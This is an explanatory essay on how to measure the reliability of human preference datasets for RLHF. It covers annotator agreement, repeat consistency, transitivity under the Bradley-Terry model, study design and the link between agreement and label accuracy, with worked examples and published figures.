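# Measuring the quality of human preference datasets: agreement, consistency and transitivity

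## What a preference dataset records and what reliability means

A preference dataset is a collection of judgments about which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of language models use such datasets for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's choices when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) gives an early description of the method, in which a person compares short stretches of an agent's behaviour and a program infers from the comparisons what the person wants. For language models, the stretches of behaviour are pieces of text. The annotators who compare them are mostly paid professionals, but sometimes they are ordinary users of a product who see two answers side by side.

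Anyone who trains on these choices or ranks models by them wants to know how good the choices are. This involves at least four separate questions, and it helps to look at a single record first.

### One record

Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a nine-year-old why the sky is blue." Response A is three friendly sentences, and response B is longer and more exact. Annotator 14 reads the pair and picks A. The full record contains the prompt (which may be a whole conversation up to that point), the two responses, the annotator's identifier and the label "A".

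A preference label can record how strongly an annotator prefers a response, as well as which response they prefer. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic that has no midpoint, so the annotator must favor one response. Most developers discard the strength of the preference before training. A 1 and a 4 on the eight-point scale both become "A chosen, B rejected", although one annotator was sure and the other nearly indifferent. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) codes a choice as (1, 0) or (0, 1) and a tie as (0.5, 0.5).

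Some datasets are built from ratings instead. Annotators score each response separately, say from 1 to 5, and the developers then pair the highest-rated response with a lower-rated one. The result looks like any other preference record, even though no annotator compared the two responses directly.

As Lambert points out, the "chosen" response is only better than the alternative it was shown with. Annotator 14 has to pick one of the two explanations of the blue sky even if both are wrong.

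*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) represents a training set as a list of four-part entries: prompt, first response, second response, and a label of 1 or −1. These entries are enough for training, but they don't record who gave each label, which an audit needs because two conflicting labels on one pair could come from two people who disagree or from one person who changed their mind.

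### From labels to scores

Developers usually use the records to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. They typically build it by adding a small output layer to a language model. They then adjust the language model they want to improve so that its responses get higher scores.

What connects scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response gets one score s, and the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

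P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A equal the difference between the two scores. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score does not change the probability of choosing A. This choice probability is the probability that a given annotator, or one drawn at random from a population, prefers A to the other response.

Suppose annotators comparing three responses to the same prompt prefer A to B with probability 0.7, and B to C with probability 0.7. Each preference has odds of 7 to 3, which correspond to a score difference of 0.847. The differences add up, so A scores 1.695 higher than C. That corresponds to odds of 49 to 9, so the model predicts that annotators would prefer A to C with probability of about 0.845, even if none of them has compared the two.

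Each record contributes a loss of −log P(chosen over rejected), as Lambert sets out, and the optimiser adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the average loss. The loss is 0.693 when the two responses score equally, 0.357 when the chosen response scores 0.847 higher, and 1.204 when it scores 0.847 lower. If seven out of ten labels favour A, the total loss is lowest when A scores 0.847 higher, so yes-or-no labels can train the model to predict a probability of 0.7.

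Developers can also skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization, as defined in Stanford's *Glossary* for its online textbook on learning from preferences, fits the same Bradley-Terry model directly to the language model, so it makes the same assumptions. A response's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under a fixed reference model.

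*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four such assumptions: preferences are transitive, they depend on a single score for each item, only the difference between scores matters, and choices are independent from pair to pair and unaffected by who is choosing. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Giving each response a single score assumes transitivity, because if s(A) exceeds s(B) and s(B) exceeds s(C), then s(A) exceeds s(C). No three scores can reproduce a circular triad, in which, for example, 70 percent prefer A to B, 70 percent prefer B to C, and 70 percent prefer C to A. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are all equal, so the model predicts 0.5 for every pair even though each pair has a 70 percent majority.

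The formula also requires more than a ranking. If annotators preferred A to C only 70 percent of the time, the order A, B, C would still describe their choices, but the predicted 0.845 would be wrong. The prediction also depends slightly on the choice of curve. The older Thurstone model, which uses a Gaussian curve where Bradley-Terry uses a logistic one, gives about 0.853 from the same two inputs, so the third decimal is not reliable.

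In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert traces the practice of representing preferences with a single number to a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Under the theorem, a single utility function represents a person's preferences if they are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions. Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions is met in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing, are sometimes circular, and reduce many qualities to one figure. He asserts this on a lecture slide without measuring it. Ranking a finite set of responses requires only completeness and transitivity, but an auditor of preference data has reason to worry about both.

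Ordinary preference data can rarely reveal circular preferences. Sun and colleagues note that annotators usually compare each response with only one other, and only once. By contrast, the public arena in which visitors compare whole chatbots had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. A typical training set compares A with B and C with D, but includes no third comparison that could contradict these results. The absence of circular preferences in such a dataset is therefore not evidence that its annotators are consistent. The reward model compensates for the missing comparisons by scoring features of the text, so a comparison made for one prompt also provides evidence about similar responses to other prompts.

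### Four questions in one word

People who speak of the "quality" of a preference dataset may have any of these in mind:

- Does the same annotator choose the same way when the pair comes round again?
- Do different annotators choose alike?
- Do the choices fit a ranking?
- Do the labels measure what they are meant to measure?

A preference dataset can be perfect in some of these respects and poor in others. If every annotator always picks the longer response, their choices are repeatable, unanimous and transitive, but the labels are no good to a buyer who wanted accuracy. If half the annotators always put brevity first and the other half always put detail first, each annotator's choices are still repeatable and transitive. But when the shorter response is also the less detailed one, two annotators drawn at random agree only half the time.

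Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which the labels measure what they are intended to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows half a kilogram too much is reliable but not valid. Psychometrics, the theory of mental tests, defines reliability numerically. Stanford gives the definition as 1 minus the ratio of error variance to total variance, so 0 is pure noise and 1 is perfect measurement.

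The definition doesn't specify what counts as error, which is most of the difficulty in applying it to preferences. An annotator's lasting taste for brevity counts as signal if the same annotator repeats the measurement, but as error if someone else does. A dataset's reliability therefore means little unless we specify who repeats the measurement. Below, repeat agreement is the share of pairs that an annotator labels the same way on seeing them again, and raw agreement is the share that two different annotators label the same way.

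Whether the second kind of variation counts as error depends on what one assumes about the task. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes two positions: either each label is a noisy reading of a truth that all annotators share, or each label is a valid, noise-free judgment from a population whose members differ. The first position suits a chemistry question and the second suits a love poem, but "Which response is more helpful?" doesn't fit neatly into either.

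### Error, difference, and no preference at all

When two labels on the same pair conflict, at least three quite different things may have happened.

The annotator may have made a mistake. Tiredness, distraction and misplaced clicks produce random error, which changes from one occasion to the next. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) models a label as a true value plus separate errors from the item, the annotator and the moment. Its example of the last is a person who answers correctly on one occasion and incorrectly on the next when asked whether Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is.

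Two annotators may also disagree consistently, each giving the same answer when asked again. In an example from Chew and colleagues, two annotators judge a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures twice. The one who knows some medicine says "true" both times, and the other says "false" both times. One of them must be mistaken, because the claim has a correct answer. When annotators consistently differ in their preferences, it's possible that neither is mistaken. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement from inattention or unclear guidelines as noise, and disagreement from people's beliefs and experience as signal that researchers should capture and analyse.

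Annotators who consistently disagree may not have different values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator reads as informative, another as emotionally supportive and another as actionable. Each may repeat their choices when shown the same pair again, even though they are answering different questions. Repeating the pair therefore cannot show whether they value different things or only read the instruction differently. A developer might respond to the first by training for different users, but the second requires rewriting the instruction.

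Finally, the annotator may have no preference but choose a response because the form requires it. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it matters for preference data as well; a later section on repeated choices covers their evidence. A non-attitude is easy to confuse with a weak preference. Someone who picks A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference, and training on it can be defensible. But the dataset also records a firm "A" when someone with no preference happens to pick it. People also make judgments that fall between the two, forming them on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. These judgments carry some information but shift with the wording.

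No single coefficient distinguishes these cases, as a small calculation shows. It uses four hypothetical populations of annotators, all judging the same pair. Annotators choose independently of each other and don't remember their earlier answers.

| Population | Probability that a random annotator picks A | Raw agreement | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards A and picks it 70% of the time | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
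| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 0.70 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 40% always pick A, 60% have no preference and pick at random | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 82% prefer A, 18% prefer B, and everyone slips 18% of the time | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Raw agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 in every row, because it depends only on how often people choose A overall. Kappa and alpha, the usual corrections for chance, are calculated from agreement between annotators, so they can't distinguish the four populations either. The Bradley-Terry model also assigns all four the same score difference, 0.847. Sun and colleagues derive the model's formula by assuming that each annotator is deterministic and that the randomness comes from differences between people, but they note that other assumptions about the source of the randomness lead to the same formula.

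Repeat agreement distinguishes the first two populations but not the last two. In the third, most annotators have no preference, while in the fourth, everyone has one but is a little careless. Asking each person the same question many times would separate these two, because some people in the third population would always give the same answer, while everyone in the fourth would waver equally. That is expensive, and real annotators remember their earlier answers. Perfect repeat agreement also does not prove that someone has a preference, since an annotator without one who always clicks the left-hand response will score 1.00 as long as the on-screen order stays the same.

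Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer models are available, with extra parameters for annotators and items, but argue that the cases call for different treatment and not just a better noise term. A more basic difficulty seems to be that, with one repeat per annotator on this pair, the lower two rows of the table predict the same data, so adding parameters cannot distinguish them.

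## Collecting labels so that their quality can be measured

How developers assign pairs to annotators determines which measures of quality they can calculate. If only one annotator labels each pair, for example, they can't measure agreement between annotators. The table shows what each measure needs.

| To measure | The dataset must contain |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement, with or without a correction for chance | Separate labels from at least two annotators on the same pair |
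| Repeat agreement | Two labels from the same annotator on the same pair, with annotator identifiers |
| The pull of the left- or right-hand position | The same pairs in both orders, with a record of the order on screen |
| Circular triads in one annotator's choices | All the pairs among three or more responses to one prompt, which the annotator judges one pair at a time |
| Whether pooled choices fit one ranking | Pairs that form loops, preferably with several labels on each |
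| How far one annotator departs from the rest | Annotator identifiers, and pairs that the annotator shares with others |
| Opposed preferences on the same pair | Every annotator's own label and its strength, before any majority vote |

### One label per pair

The usual design of one pair per prompt can't reveal circular preferences, and if each pair has only one label, it can't reveal disagreement either. Take annotator 14's choice of response A to the question about the blue sky. A second annotator might have picked B, and so might annotator 14 a week later, but the record would be the same in either case. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help. If a reward model predicts unseen labels better than chance, the labels are not pure noise, but when it gets a label wrong, the developer can't tell whether the model or the annotator made the mistake.

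In NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset, only one person rated each response. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) required at least three annotators for its successor, *HelpSteer2*, because early trials had convinced them that agreement between annotators matters for training.

Some new datasets still lack the overlapping labels needed to measure agreement. Zhang, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization*, collected written explanations of how much disaster damage a social media post shows. Three contributors scored machine-written drafts, and two expert reviewers then checked or rewrote them, which produced 287 pairs of a rejected draft and its revision. Each contributor worked on a separate set of drafts so that the team could cover more of them, but this meant the team could not calculate kappa or alpha.

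The team compared the two reviewers' acceptance rates instead. One reviewer accepted 642 of 786 drafts and the other 642 of 785, and the team concluded that both applied the criteria consistently. But the reviewers had also seen different drafts, so the matching rates show only that neither was stricter overall. Even if they had judged the same drafts, their raw agreement could have been anywhere from 63 to 100 percent. Two people who each accepted 82 percent of drafts at random would also have matching rates, and they would agree 70 percent of the time. The team argues that expert correction is a stronger safeguard than duplicate labels. It may be better for catching errors, but it doesn't show how often a second expert would have decided differently. The team could have estimated this by having both reviewers check the same 200 drafts.

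### How many pairs to label twice

An estimate of raw agreement behaves like an opinion poll. If two annotators agree on a share p of n randomly chosen pairs, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 65 percent agreement on 400 pairs, the margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, so the true rate plausibly lies between 60 and 70 percent. In a collection of 10,000 labels, those 400 second labels make up 4 percent of the total. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 2,200 pairs.

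Four hundred pairs are too few to detect modest differences between groups. If crowdworkers agree on 65 percent of 400 pairs and experts agree on 70 percent of another 400, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of 6.5 points. When two annotators label the same 50 pairs, their agreement rate has a margin of error of 13 points.

The formula also holds only if the pairs are independent. Pairs from the same prompt usually aren't, because an annotator who misreads the prompt may misjudge all of them. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between the results for two pairs from the same prompt. If 400 pairs come in groups of six and ρ is 0.3, they give the same precision as 160 independent pairs, and the margin grows from 4.7 to 7.4 points.

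Agreement also depends on which responses the annotators compare. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of how to evaluate long answers to research questions, found lower agreement when the competing systems were close in quality. Agreement rose substantially when the analysis was limited to three systems, one strong, one middling and one weak. A developer could therefore raise raw agreement by pairing good responses with bad ones. To measure agreement across the dataset, an auditor has to draw the pairs for double labelling at random from all the pairs in it.

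Even when every pair has several labels, any two annotators may have labelled few of the same pairs. HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 annotators, and Wang and colleagues note that they rarely worked on the same samples. With such data, one can average over all annotators but not compare two particular people. One remedy is to have everyone label a shared set of pairs.

### Comparisons that form a loop

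Checking whether choices fit a ranking requires comparisons that could contradict each other. In a comparison graph, each response is a point, and a line joins two responses if someone has compared them. If annotators compare A with B and B with C, the graph is a chain. Suppose 70 percent prefer A to B and 60 percent prefer B to C. The Bradley-Terry model fits both figures exactly with scores of 1.253 for A, 0.405 for B and 0 for C, and it would have fitted 55 and 90 percent just as well. Only a comparison of A with C could contradict the model's scores.

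In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) prove that their test cannot detect a lack of fit when the graph of comparisons is a tree, meaning that it is connected but has no loops. The test adds up the squared gaps between the observed comparisons and those predicted from the best-fitting scores, and in a tree this total is always zero, whatever the number of items. It takes 19 comparisons to connect 20 responses, and only further comparisons can expose a misfit. A dataset with one pair per prompt is thousands of separate trees with two responses each, so the test cannot detect a lack of fit there either. The proof covers comparisons on a continuous scale, but the reasoning also applies to yes-or-no choices, because the scores in a tree can always match every observed proportion.

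Singh and Davidov state that to detect inconsistency, annotators must have compared all three pairs in at least one inconsistent triad. In principle, a longer loop seems to be enough. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, no ranking fits, even if nobody has compared A with C or B with D. Counting circular triads, however, requires complete triads.

Complete triads are scarce when developers choose pairs at random. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, a study of language models as judges, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) point out that if each pair has a probability p of appearing in the data, all three pairs in a triad appear with probability p³. Twenty responses form 190 pairs and 1,140 triads. With p = 0.3, annotators compare about 57 pairs, but only about 31 triads are complete (1,140 × 0.027).

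The share of circular triads among those 31 is still an unbiased estimate of the share among all 1,140, as long as the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the outcomes. In simulations with 30 items, Pokharel and colleagues found that estimates from only a fifth of the pairs were still right on average but varied more. With only 31 triads, it is easy to miss a problem. If 5 percent of all triads were circular, a sample of 31 would contain none about one time in five, treating the triads as independent. For comparison, an annotator who picked at random would make 25 percent of triads circular on average.

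About the same number of comparisons gives more complete triads when annotators compare fewer responses. Comparing all 55 pairs among 11 responses gives 165 complete triads. Using 54 comparisons to cover 18 prompts with three responses each gives only 18, but tests the annotators on a wider range of material. Collecting several labels on each pair also helps, because a circular triad built from three single labels may result from one mistake. With only one label per pair, Singh and Davidov need outside information about either the amount of noise or which items to suspect.

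### Why a ranking cannot contradict itself

Asking annotators to rank several responses is a quick way to get many comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues did this for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early family of instruction-following models, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). To speed up collection, they asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt from best to worst. They then expanded each ranking into all its pairs, which gives six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine.

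Pairs expanded from a ranking are always transitive, because an annotator who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Even an annotator who ranked nine responses at random would produce no circular triads among the 84 possible, whereas choosing at random in 36 separate comparisons would produce 21 on average. Pokharel and colleagues describe a ranking method that never violates transitivity, although its rankings vary widely from one run to the next. The absence of circular triads in expanded rankings is therefore not evidence that the annotators were consistent.

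Rating each response separately also prevents circular preferences within one annotator's labels. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response on five-point scales, so pairs built from one annotator's scores can tie, but they can't place A above B, B above C and C above A. Ratings and rankings can still be checked for disagreement between annotators and for circular majority preferences, which can occur even when every individual ranking is transitive.

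Expanding rankings into pairs also makes a dataset look larger than it is. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs from the same ranking were so strongly correlated that shuffling all the pairs together made the reward model overfit in a single pass. They solved this by treating all the pairs from a prompt as one unit in training. An auditor calculating margins of error should likewise not count 36 pairs from one ranking as 36 independent judgments.

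A test of transitivity has to present the pairs one at a time, ideally with other prompts in between so that annotators don't remember their earlier choices. Suppose a developer sets aside 100 prompts with three responses each, which makes 300 pairs. Two annotators label all of them, and each later labels 100 again, half with the two responses in reversed order on screen. This takes 800 labels and yields 300 pairs for measuring raw agreement, 200 repeats for measuring each annotator's consistency, and 100 complete triads per annotator for testing transitivity. Comparing the reversed repeats with the unreversed ones shows whether position affects the choices.

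### What a published dataset leaves out

Developers may collect all of this and publish only part of it. They often replace several labels with the majority's choice, which makes a two-to-one vote look the same as a unanimous one. Majority labels also exaggerate preferences. If 70 percent of a population prefers A, three annotators drawn at random produce a majority for A 78 percent of the time, and five do so 84 percent of the time. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the three-person majorities would learn a score difference of 1.29, whereas the individual labels imply 0.847.

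When two annotators disagree, there is no majority label. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs, two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts disagree 50.1 percent of the time, so assigning a single expert label to every pair requires an arbitrary rule for about half of them.

Filtering can hide even more disagreement. HelpSteer2 began with three annotators per sample and added two more when the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Wang and colleagues kept only the three annotators who agreed most for each sample, then removed the samples whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points, about 10 percent of the total. Quality control also removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Altogether, about half of all annotations were excluded from the final dataset. Wang and colleagues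 wanted to reduce noise for training, but they acknowledge that some of the differences may reflect individual preferences.

Keeping the closest three of five labels can produce agreement even when annotators choose at random. If five annotators each toss a coin to choose between A and B, at least three tosses must match, so the three closest labels always agree perfectly, although the true raw agreement is 50 percent. The effect is weaker for HelpSteer2 because its five-point scores leave more room for disagreement, but it still raises the measured agreement.

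Selecting annotators can have a similar effect. Ouyang and colleagues chose theirs partly for agreement with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cut-off of 75 percent. This doesn't seem to have inflated the agreement rate, because a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed with each other slightly more often.

HelpSteer2's original release contained combined scores without annotator identifiers, so outsiders could not recalculate its agreement or examine the samples that the filter had removed. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) later released the individual labels for both HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, with the support of the datasets' creators. This version of HelpSteer2 includes the disputed samples and has about 12,000 pairs, up from about 10,000. But datasets that keep several annotators' labels separate are still scarce, according to *Whose Gold?*.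 Developers who prefer to train on filtered majority labels can still publish the raw labels, with anonymous annotator identifiers and a mark on every sample that the filter removed.

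## Measuring how often annotators agree

With two annotators, raw agreement is the share of pairs that they label the same way. With more than two, it can be calculated in several ways, which can give very different percentages. In this hypothetical example, four annotators and an expert judge the same six pairs.

| Pair | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
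| 1 | A | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | B | A |
| 3 | A | A | A | B | A |
| 4 | B | A | B | B | B |
| 5 | A | A | B | A | B |
| 6 | A | B | A | B | B |

| Measure | Matches | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators 1 and 2 only | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Average over all combinations of two annotators | 23 of 36 | 64% |
| Unanimous pairs | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Each annotator and the majority, own vote included | 17 of 20 | 85% |
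| Each annotator and the majority of the other three | 17 of 24 | 71% |
| Each annotator and the expert | 13 of 24 | 54% |

When there are several annotators, the usual figure is the agreement rate averaged over all combinations of two annotators. This average hides some variation, since annotators 1 and 3 agree on 83 percent of pairs but annotators 2 and 3 agree on only 50 percent.

The 85 percent figure overstates agreement, because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. If three people chose by tossing coins, each would match the majority 75 percent of the time. Comparing each annotator with the majority of the others removes this effect. It also allows pair 6 to be included, which has no overall majority, because the other three annotators always side two to one against the one left out. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for how well models follow instructions, collected four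 labels per pair and reports leave-one-out rates. Four labels are convenient because the three remaining annotators can't tie if they must choose A or B.

Annotators can agree with each other but disagree with an expert, as all four do in pair 2, so agreement with an expert has to be measured separately. But experts also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any annotator can match them.

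### Published agreement rates

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI paper on summarising Reddit posts, reports that hired annotators agreed with each other on 72 percent of comparisons in the training data. On summaries from one model, they agreed with OpenAI's researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6 percent agreement among the annotators who produced the training data and 77.3 percent among a separate group who had not taken the screening test.

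*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, not among the crowdworkers themselves. The figure comes from about 320 samples, so its margin of error is about 5 points. The researchers also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

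OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) asked people to choose the best of four texts. Researchers and annotators agreed only about 38 percent of the time on summaries of Reddit posts and 44 percent on texts judged for sentiment. But random guessing would produce only 25 percent agreement with four options, compared with 50 percent with two.

Among newer datasets, *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, had students compare responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had experts compare long AI-written research reports. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) shows how high agreement can be, though it is not about AI responses.

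| Source | Year | Task | Annotators | Ties | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | 2019 | Choose the best of four texts | A researcher and a hired annotator | One choice required | 38–44% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Compare summaries | Two hired annotators | Excluded if either person is indifferent | 72% |
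| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Rank 4–9 responses to varied instructions | About 40 contractors | Not stated with the figure | 72.6%; 77.3% in the separate group |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 2022 | Compare replies in a conversation | Researchers and crowdworkers | Ties and weakest preferences excluded | About 63% |
| *RMB* | 2024 | Compare helpfulness or harmlessness | Students | Not stated with the figure | 70% helpfulness; 86% harmlessness |
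| *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* | 2026 | Choose the better-matched image and caption | 8 | Only two labels | 95% |
| Lv and colleagues | 2026 | Compare research reports (5,651 pairs) | 3 experts per pair, from a pool of 16 | Not allowed | 71.4% |

The older figures are those the developers reported at publication. Zhao (2026), in a lecture in *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, puts human agreement at about 66 percent for AlpacaFarm, a 2023 system that uses language models to simulate annotators.

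An auditor can sometimes check one published figure against another. With three annotators and no ties, either all three agree or exactly two do. When only two agree, that is one of the three possible pairings of annotators, so if u is the share of unanimous pairs in the dataset, raw agreement must be u + (1 − u)/3. Lv and colleagues report that 57.8 percent of pairs were unanimous, which implies raw agreement of 71.9 percent, but they report 71.4 percent. Their guidelines provide for a fourth annotator in some cases, which may explain the gap.

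### Why the rates do not form a league table

The percentages in the table depend on the pairs, the rules and the filtering as well as on the people, so they don't show that image captioners are better annotators than experts on research reports.

Agreement seems to depend most on how similar the two responses are. In the summarisation project, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 65 percent of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80 percent of the time when one was a human-written reference and the other came from a weaker model. The judges and the task were the same, so the 15-point difference is good evidence that agreement falls as responses become more alike. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* also found lower agreement when the competing systems were close in quality.

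Agreement can vary much more between single pairs. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two examples from the summarisation data, each with 22 votes. In one, two paraphrases of a question about a road trip received 11 votes each. In the other, all 22 people rejected a muddled summary of a post about dating a married man. They argue that the difference in quality between the two texts strongly influences how much people agree.

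The Bradley-Terry model also predicts that annotators agree more often when the difference in score between two responses is larger. If two annotators choose independently, they agree 53 percent of the time when the difference is 0.5, 61 percent when it is 1, 79 percent when it is 2 and 91 percent when it is 3.

Datasets differ in how similar their paired responses are. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) measured this by converting each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then comparing the two lists in each pair. Anthropic's dataset had many more similar pairs than UltraFeedback, another widely used preference dataset. This might help to explain Anthropic's low agreement figure, although responses with nearly the same meaning can still differ in quality if one contains a serious error. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each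 question because they thought that obvious choices would teach a model little. In the image-caption study, by contrast, many comparisons were between items with very different ratings, which its authors give as one reason for the high agreement.

Agreement also varies with what annotators are judging. The students who annotated *RMB* agreed 16 percentage points more often about harmlessness than about helpfulness. Lv and colleagues found more agreement on law and regulation than on the arts (0.50 versus 0.35, corrected for chance).

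Instructions can settle questions on which annotators would otherwise differ. Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. Lv and colleagues defined four criteria and told annotators which should take priority when they conflicted, with alignment to the question first and coherence last. OpenAI's summarisation researchers reached about 95 percent agreement when they discussed the comparisons, but labels given after a discussion are no longer independent.

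How ties are counted can change the agreement rate by 10 points for the same judgments. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs of responses. They prefer the same response in 60 pairs and opposite responses in 20. Both are indifferent in 5, and only one is indifferent in the remaining 15. The agreement rate is 65% if a tie counts as a third label, and 75% if every pair with a tie is excluded.

- If the auditor excludes every pair on which someone was indifferent, agreement is 60 out of 80, or 75 percent.
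- If "tie" counts as a third label, agreement is 65 out of 100.
- If the form has no tie option and indifferent annotators pick at random, agreement will be about 70 percent.

Annotators also differ in how readily they declare a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, some annotators never declared a tie and one did in 25.7 percent of comparisons. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. The study suggests that too many ties obscure real differences in quality, though annotators who pay less attention might also declare more ties. Lv and colleagues removed the tie option after a pilot because they found that it concentrated answers on borderline pairs.

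Finally, developers filter both annotators and pairs. OpenAI kept summarisation annotators who agreed sufficiently with its researchers and dismissed the weakest performers, whereas Anthropic selected crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their conversations. Lv and colleagues required 80 percent agreement with the correct answers on 20 practice pairs and retrained anyone who later fell below 80 percent on hidden test pairs. They also sent pairs that failed an audit back for new labels, so the 71.4 percent describes the pairs that remained after the audit. *RMB* built a "golden set" only from pairs on which all three annotators agreed, so their agreement on that set is 100 percent, however unreliable they are on other pairs.

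### What agreement implies about accuracy

A developer who learns that annotators agree 63 percent of the time may want to know how often they are right. With some strong assumptions, there is an exact answer. Suppose that one response in every pair really is better, and that each annotator independently picks it with the same probability q. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

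agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

Agreement of 63 percent implies a q of about 0.755, and 72 percent implies 0.832. In each case 1 − q is also a solution, since annotators who were wrong 75.5 percent of the time would agree just as often as annotators who were right 75.5 percent of the time. Choosing between the two solutions requires assuming that annotators are right more often than not.

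A majority of three annotators is right when at least two of them are right, which has a probability of q³ + 3q²(1 − q). With q = 0.755, that is 85 percent, and a majority of five is right 90 percent of the time. On these assumptions, taking a majority vote over mediocre labels can produce fairly good ones.

Anthropic's 63 percent doesn't quite fit the formula, because it measures agreement between two different groups, researchers and crowdworkers. It implies an accuracy of 0.755 only if both groups are equally accurate. If the researchers were right 90 percent of the time, the same agreement would mean the crowdworkers were right only 66 percent of the time.

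OpenAI's summarisation data provides a test of the model. On pairs with enough labels, single annotators agreed with researchers 72 percent of the time, and the majority of three annotators agreed with them 77 percent of the time. Annotators also agreed with each other 72 percent of the time in the training data, which gives a q of 0.832 if everyone has the same q. With that value, the model predicts that the majority of three should agree with a researcher 78 percent of the time, close to the observed 77 percent. This doesn't show that the researchers were right, since they may have shared the annotators' biases.

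**Shared biases** are the more serious problem. Suppose annotators pick the better response with a probability of 0.755 on 80 percent of pairs. On the other 20 percent, the worse response is longer and more confident, and they pick it with the same probability. Two annotators would agree 63 percent of the time on both kinds of pair, but single labels would be right only 65 percent of the time overall, majorities of three 71 percent and majorities of five 74 percent. Even with a thousand annotators, the majority would be right only about 80 percent of the time.

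**Unequal difficulty** also breaks the calculation. If every annotator picks the better response on 26 percent of pairs and tosses a coin on the rest, agreement is again 63 percent, because two coin tosses match half the time. A single label is right 63 percent of the time, and so is the majority label from any odd number of annotators, because the majority is still right only half the time on the pairs decided by coin toss.

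That example is extreme, but difficulty clearly varies. If all 22 people who judged the road-trip summaries had a q of 0.832, the chance of an 11–11 split would be about 0.03 percent. Gooding and Mansoor presumably chose a striking example, but such a split is hard to reconcile with all pairs being equally difficult. A milder mixture also lowers the estimates. If q is 0.85 on half the pairs and 0.587 on the other half, agreement is still 63 percent, but a majority vote among three annotators is right 78 percent of the time and a vote among five 82 percent.

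The formula still gives an upper limit on accuracy. If p is the probability that a random annotator picks the better response in a particular pair, agreement on that pair is ½ + ½(2p − 1)². Overall agreement therefore depends on the average of (2p − 1)², which is never smaller than the square of the average of 2p − 1. So if annotators from one pool choose independently and agree 63 percent of the time, their labels are right at most 75.5 percent of the time. The 85 and 90 percent figures for majorities are upper limits for the same reason. Shared biases and unequal difficulty can only make the true figures lower.

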